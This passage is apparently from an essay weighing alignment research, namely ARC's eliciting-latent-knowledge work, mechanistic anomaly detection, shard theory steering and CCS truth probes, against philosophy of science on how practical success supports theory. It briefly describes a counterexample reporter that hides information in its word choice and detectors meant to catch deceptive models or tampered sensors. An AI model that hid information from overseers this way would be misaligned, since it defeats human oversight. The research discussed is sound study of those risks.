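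ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, mostly for ideas that got past its existing counterexamples. None solved the problem. One family of proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI do its work, on the theory that only true answers would help. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway and encodes the useful information in its choice of words.

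These failures show that ELK is difficult, at least by ARC's strict standard. They are not evidence that models lack latent knowledge, just as a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a theorem is false. The counterexamples are a kind of progress because later researchers can check new ideas against them.

Later in 2022, ARC proposed another way to detect the diamond's theft, called mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea was to formally explain why a model behaves as it does on cases that people trust, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. In ordinary footage, the diamond appears in every frame because it is still in the vault. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, the diamond still appears in every frame, but because of the photograph. A detector could raise an alarm without being able to say what had happened, so this approach does not require the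 translation into human terms that ELK did.

The explanations ARC has in mind are less strict than proofs. They estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If two alarms each ring on 10% of nights, the first estimate is that both ring on 1% of nights. If we then learned that the same faulty wire sets off both, we would raise the estimate. A good explanation of a network would include enough of these connections to account for its behaviour.

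In 2025 David Matolcsi described obstacles to several parts of this plan. Nobody knew how to find such explanations for a large trained network with a reasonable amount of resources. Even with an explanation, a detector would be of little use if it flagged everything unusual. It would have to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty, since a new situation can make a network produce a familiar output in an unfamiliar way.

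ARC has since worked on more limited goals. One is to estimate a network's average output from its weights, matching the accuracy of running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Progress on this goal is easier to judge than progress on ELK because it has a clear measure of success. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for people trying to understand networks completely. The largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and failed.

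## How much credit or blame passes from a technique to its theory

Direct tests of the three theories are scarce, so people often judge a theory by the techniques it inspired. They think better of shard theory if steering works and worse of ELK if CCS performs worse than hoped. Philosophers of science have long argued about when a practical success supports the theory behind it. Their examples mostly come from physics and chemistry, but the arguments apply to alignment research with little change.

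### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science* that he wanted to separate how scientific theories actually develop from a rational reconstruction of them. A dream can give a chemist an idea about a molecule's shape, but a reason to believe it would have to come from something else, such as measurements of the molecule.

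Turner's account of how shard theory led to the cheese vector belongs to the context of discovery. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin points out that this context also includes descriptions of how scientists judge ideas, because justification concerns only the approval an idea deserves, whether or not it gets any. The popularity of steering, the excitement about CCS and Turner's regrets about the power-seeking theorems therefore belong there too. These reactions can be evidence if people had good reasons for them, but then we should look at the reasons.

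### Facts that a theorist already knew

In 1974 Alan Musgrave compared three rules under which a fact that everyone already knew might give a theory that explains it less support than a successful prediction would. Worrall (2006) sets out and criticises these rules in *Theory-Confirmation and History*. The first counts as support only facts that nobody knew when the theorist proposed the theory. The second also counts known facts, as long as the theorist didn't use them to construct the theory. The third, which Musgrave preferred, counts any fact that the theory's best rival doesn't also predict.

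Mercury's orbit is the standard test case. It shifts slightly each century, and Newtonian physics couldn't account for all of the shift. Astronomers already knew this when Einstein explained it with general relativity, so he gets no credit under the rule about timing, which seems wrong. He does get credit under the other two rules, because he hadn't used the shift to build his theory and Newtonian physics predicted the wrong shift.

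Worrall agrees that timing is irrelevant but rejects Musgrave's preferred rule. He argues that if two theories naturally predict a fact, the fact supports both and gives no reason to prefer either. In his view, when a scientist uses data to fill in a detail of a theory, the data support that detail, but only for someone who already accepts the rest of the theory.

His example is the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The wave theory of light doesn't specify this wavelength, so a physicist shines the light through two slits and measures the bright bands on a screen. If the slits are 0.1 mm apart, the screen is 1 m away and the bands are 5.9 mm apart, the wavelength is about 0.1 × 5.9 / 1,000 mm, or 0.00059 mm. This is excellent evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave. But the measurement doesn't support the wave theory, because any other spacing would have given another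 wavelength. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory too.

The maze project contains examples of both kinds. The mouse sometimes pursued neither the cheese nor the corner. Someone who already accepts shard theory can use this finding to decide which version to believe, but it doesn't support the theory itself, because one could explain almost any route by adding goals. The weak effect of straight-line distance can support the theory a little, because Turner proposed testing for it before the project began.

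Pope and Turner didn't build shard theory to fit the steering results either, so those results pass Worrall's test. Musgrave's rule was really about comparing theories, which here means asking whether the results favour shard theory over its rivals.

### False theories that worked

Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of successful theories whose central objects don't exist. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medieval medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and the ether (a medium that supposedly carried light).

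Laudan counted a theory as successful if it explained a range of things and led to confirmed predictions. Some of his examples would also meet a stricter standard. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory made the absurd-sounding prediction that a round disc's shadow would have a bright spot at its centre, and experiment confirmed it.

Caloric, another item on the list, was supposed to be a fluid that made things hot. The French engineer Sadi Carnot used this idea to calculate how much work a heat engine could do. He thought caloric did work as it flowed from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water turns a mill wheel, and that none of it was used up. The essay *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* describes his analysis as still important today, though he based all of it on the idea that heat is a fluid.

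Carnot concluded that no engine could beat a limit set by the two temperatures it works between. In modern terms, the limit is 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero, so an engine working between 400 and 300 degrees can turn at most a quarter of its heat into work. If it takes in 100 units of heat and does 25 units of work, only 75 reach the cold side. Carnot's mistaken theory of heat implied that all 100 would, but he was right that there is a limit.

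Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied to Laudan that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes several ways to identify those parts. Kitcher separates posits that a theory's explanations use from posits that merely seem to have to exist if the explanations are true. Psillos asks whether scientists could have derived the successful prediction without a given hypothesis, or with another reasonable one in its place.

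Peter Vickers argues that a hypothesis deserves no credit if it helped only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Carnot arguably needed only the claim that heat can do work as it passes from hot to cold, not that heat is a fluid. Philosophers still argue about whether this rescues caloric theory as a whole, since some of its other successes may have relied on the fluid's supposed properties. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that basic standards of historical adequacy are strong enough to help judge this dispute.

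Vickers's rule applies to steering. Shard theory implies that activations carry information about goals, but steering needs only the weaker claim that activations contain some consistent direction that later layers use. Most of the credit for steering should therefore go to the linear representation hypothesis, not to shard theory.

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that it is easy to pick out the right parts of a theory once we know which ones survived. To decide what to believe now, we need a way to pick them out while the theory is still in use, and eminent scientists have done badly at this. Antoine Lavoisier thought one could hardly conceive of the phenomena of heat without a special fluid, and James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between bodies must have a material medium to travel in. Later physicists discarded both the fluid and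 the medium.

Psillos answers that scientists can sometimes find the source of a success without knowing what theory will come next. Newton's law of attraction, for example, explained most of the shift in Mercury's orbit through the pull of the other planets. Einstein could recognise without general relativity that this was a real success that any new theory of gravity had to preserve.

Alignment researchers have an advantage over historians because they can rebuild a technique without part of its theory and see if it still works. The comparison of CCS with ordinary clustering showed that the consistency loss contributed little to CCS's performance, and researchers didn't have to wait for a later theory to learn this. Stanford's worry still applies to any assumption that nobody has thought of removing. If Maxwell couldn't conceive of a version of his theory without a medium, he couldn't have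 tested one.

### Working out the size of an update

Bayes' theorem turns the evidence link into a calculation. Let *p* be the probability we give a theory before seeing a result. Let *a* be the probability of the result if the theory is true, and *b* its probability if the theory is false. After seeing the result, the theory's probability should be

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities. Suppose shard theory starts with a probability of 0.30. We then learn that steering works in language models, which had a probability of 0.8 if shard theory is true and 0.7 if it isn't. The second figure is high because a model that can write both cheerful and gloomy text might well have a direction for the difference even if shard theory is false. Shard theory's new probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33.

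Now suppose researchers find they can edit a maze-solving agent's goals separately. This would be surprising if the agent had a single fixed goal, so we might give the result a probability of 0.7 if shard theory is true and 0.35 otherwise. Starting again from 0.30, the new probability is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.245), or about 0.46. The size of the change depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on how impressive or useful the result is. That ratio is 2 here and about 1.14 for language models.

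The figure of 0.35 depends on what "otherwise" means. An agent with one fixed goal would probably not have separately editable goals, but an agent with one shared mechanism and adjustable targets, like the Heist network, easily might. The table shows how much this matters if shard theory starts with a probability of 0.30 and its rivals share the remaining 0.70.

| Rival to shard theory | Chance of the maze result under the rival | Shard theory afterwards |
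|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| An even mixture of both rivals | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| One mechanism with adjustable targets | 0.60 | 0.33 |

With the even mixture, the fixed goal falls from 0.35 to 0.08, while the adjustable mechanism rises from 0.35 to 0.46, the same as shard theory. The maze result would then be strong evidence against the fixed goal but almost none against the adjustable mechanism. People who disagree about how much the mazes support shard theory may be comparing it with different rivals.

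We also can't be sure that the team edited goals, because the edits may instead have changed what the network represented about the maze. If the goals had turned out not to be separately editable, the probability of shard theory would have fallen to about 0.17. Someone who is 60% sure that the edits changed goals should therefore take a weighted average of 0.46 and 0.17, which is about 0.34, so this doubt removes most of the support that the experiment gave the theory.

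We also should not multiply the two updates together as if they were independent. Once an edit has worked in a maze network, we should expect similar edits to work in language models whether or not shard theory is true.

### When a technique fails

The same figures also show how much blame a failure would deserve. If steering had failed completely in language models, shard theory's probability would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.22. Before the experiment, success had a probability of 0.73 and failure 0.27, and the theory's probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome was, average exactly 0.30. Nobody can expect an experiment to raise a theory's probability on average, so anyone who would have counted success as evidence for the theory has to count failure as evidence against it.

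A technique's success can change confidence in its theory by a different amount than its failure would. Success was likely whether or not shard theory is true, so it raises confidence in the theory by only three points, while failure, which was less expected, would have lowered it by eight.

Steering's record is mixed and falls between these outcomes. If we give such a record a probability of 0.6 whether or not shard theory is true, our probability for the theory stays at 0.30.

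A failed prediction is also hard to blame on one assumption. Worrall recalls the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions. If a steering experiment fails, the researchers may have chosen poor example prompts, an unsuitable layer or an unsuitable strength, or the network may not encode the behaviour as a direction.

Defenders of a theory can use this freedom well or abuse it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers then found that planet, Neptune. Defenders of phlogiston had to explain why some substances gain weight when they burn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which clashed with everything else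 people knew about substances.

A shard theorist might say that steering fails for some behaviour because the network encodes the relevant shards nonlinearly. This explanation could be correct, like the proposal that an unseen planet, Neptune, was disturbing Uranus's orbit, or it could be an ad hoc defence of the theory, like the proposal that phlogiston has negative weight. To show that it is more than an ad hoc defence, the theorist would have to find a nonlinear edit that controls the behaviour where ordinary steering failed.

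Patience with an unsuccessful theory is sometimes right, however. Laudan points out that some theories did badly for a long time even though their central objects exist. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly abandoned atomic theory because it was so unsuccessful. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for about thirty years before geologists heavily modified and adopted it. A theory that has produced no useful techniques may be false, or researchers may have the wrong version of it.

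In the case of CCS, most of the blame belongs to Burns's hope that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way CCS looks for. The experiments with bananas and invented opinions count against that hope. They don't count against ELK in the same way, because ELK is a problem, and the failure of one proposed solution is no reason to think the problem isn't real.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned much like this. They had been excited about CCS and had hoped to use it to detect deception by comparing what a model knows with what it says. After their experiments, they returned to their earlier view of ELK, which was that a full solution was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and that partial solutions were hard but possible.

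A disappointing result can cancel an earlier gain in confidence without pushing confidence below where it started. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of finding a good partial solution by checking for consistency, and raises it to 25% on reading that CCS works. The researcher then learns that a probe for widely held opinions would have produced the same results. This removes the reason for the increase, so the estimate goes back to 10%. It should fall further only if there is also new evidence that such methods fail.

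Farquhar and colleagues had some evidence of that kind and were pessimistic about consistency methods in general. But this added little about the worst case, because the ELK report had already warned about consistency checks. They also thought researchers could probably use labelled examples in many ordinary cases. The failure led them to propose new requirements for anyone who claims to have found a model's knowledge: to show that the feature doesn't also track something else, and that it represents this model's knowledge in particular rather than knowledge in general.

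The researchers were fairly lenient towards one of their own hypotheses. After their experiment with political beliefs failed, most of them still gave a 90–95% probability that CCS could pick up other people's mistaken beliefs, and one gave 75%. Supporters of CCS could also blame a bug or a weak model for its failures, and we should judge such excuses by the same standard on both sides.

Turner's doubts about the power-seeking theorems are a different kind of failure, because no experiment went wrong. An author's change of mind is evidence against the work only to the extent that it is more likely if the work is flawed than if it is sound. Turner had adopted a view of reward that conflicts with the usual reading of the theorems, so some doubts were likely whether or not the theorems are relevant to alignment. Suppose the probability of those doubts was 0.6 if the theorems are relevant and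 0.8 if they aren't. A reader who initially gave the theorems a 0.50 probability of being relevant should then lower it to about 0.43.

Even this small change mostly disappears once the reader has examined Turner's argument about reward directly, because counting both the argument and Turner's acceptance of it would count one reason twice.

### Whether an early forecast is evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether an early success like Turner's 60% forecast deserves extra credit. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person records 99 coin flips and then guesses that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right.

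Most of us would trust only the second person about the last flip. Maher argues that this person's successes are evidence of a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, less than one in a billion billion billion. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, likewise argues that successful predictions are evidence of a predictor's general credibility, citing the elements that Dmitri Mendeleev predicted from his periodic law.

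John Maynard Keynes thought that a hypothesis gains no support merely from being proposed before anyone sees the data. People who propose one that early usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger.

These views can be reconciled. An early success can be evidence that a forecaster had good reasons when we can't inspect those reasons. Where we can inspect them, as we partly can with Turner, the timing adds less evidence. The team's stated reason for optimism was its easy early success, and that reason didn't come from shard theory, so the forecast is better evidence of Turner's judgement than of the theory.

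It is also only one forecast, whereas Maher's predictor was right 99 times in a row. Suppose we start out equally inclined to trust Turner, who gave the event a 60% chance, and somebody who gave it 40%. When the event happens, the probability that Turner is the one to trust should rise from 50% to only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

The number of forecasts also matters. Leslie Kish described a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found some strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. If a research team makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. Turner's public questionnaire was valuable because it fixed the questions before outsiders knew the answers, so readers can count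 the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

### Whether shard theory's true claims were already known

One reviewer on LessWrong argued that most of shard theory's claims were true or nearly true, but almost none of the true ones were new. Similar ideas already existed in predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and in models of the mind as a collection of agents. The reviewer thought the new claims were mostly confused, and that the new vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find the older work.

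Shard theory is no less likely to be true because several fields separately reached one of its claims. If anything, that claim deserves a higher starting probability. But the overlap changes what the experiments can support. If an older theory also implies that agents have several goals that depend on context, a maze result that favours this claim supports both theories equally. Evidence for shard theory in particular has to come from what it adds, such as the claim, which steering doesn't test, that developers can choose a schedule of rewards that reliably produces the values they want.

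The complaint that shard theory is unoriginal is also weaker as an objection to its usefulness. The older ideas were available to anyone, but Turner's team used them to edit a maze network. The same reviewer credited shard theory with making the ideas visible and getting some people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values, which a restatement can do without adding anything true.

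### Attention that a result doesn't deserve

CCS attracted a lot of attention. A site moderator who promoted the essay by Farquhar and colleagues wrote that people often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The moderator knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start working in the area within the previous year or two.

Another commenter thought that many of these people had badly overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood what Burns's team had done and why it worked. The commenter considered the ideas in Burns's essay good and fairly original, but thought they would have spread much less if readers had understood how modest the results were. Someone else suggested that people were excited because the ELK report was still new, research on the insides of models was fashionable, and they wanted a mathematical account of truth to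 succeed.

If that is right, a weak result did bring an idea more attention than the result justified, though the idea may still have deserved that attention. Burns's argument for avoiding human labels could be made without the experiments, and it can be assessed without them. The right correction is to ignore the inflated impression of the results and judge the argument again, as Farquhar and colleagues did with ELK.

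The attention drew researchers to CCS who could have worked on something else. It also brought critics, who quickly found the flaws and developed better tests. Without that attention, the method might have kept its good reputation for longer.

### Paying for a theory that may be false

If false theories can lead to good techniques, perhaps a funder should support a theory with a good record of producing them and not worry much about whether it is true. Some physicists around 1900 similarly treated hypotheses about atoms as useful for arriving at equations and disposable afterwards. Ludwig Boltzmann objected that they couldn't construct the equations without assuming something like atoms, so they were relying on the assumptions they claimed to have discarded. Atoms turned out to be real, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and work by Einstein and Jean Perrin convinced most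 of the doubters.

If a theory has produced useful techniques, that is a reason to expect more from it, but its credit should exclude the value of what others would have found anyway. Suppose a year of work on a theory costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing a technique worth $20 million. The expected return is $2 million, which looks like a good investment. But if there is a 75% chance that someone else would soon have found the same technique, the expected gain falls to $0.5 million, half the cost.

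Steering shows how hard it is to subtract what would have happened without the theory. The basic technique would still exist without shard theory because of work by Subramani and colleagues, but the simpler method and the experiments on agents might not. A funder would have to estimate how long others would have taken to produce them. One success is also a small sample, and a fair record would include theories that attracted as much work and led to nothing.

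Whether a theory is true matters less to a funder when the techniques it suggests are easy to test. Anyone with a suitable model can try a steering vector in an afternoon, so a bad suggestion wastes little more than that. The theory's truth matters much more when people act on it directly. A developer who skips a safeguard because shard theory suggests that trained agents won't seek reward is relying on the theory being right about that agent. Truth probes are harder to judge because easy tests cover only questions people can already answer. A funder could pay for many promising probes without learning which of them work on the questions people can't answer.
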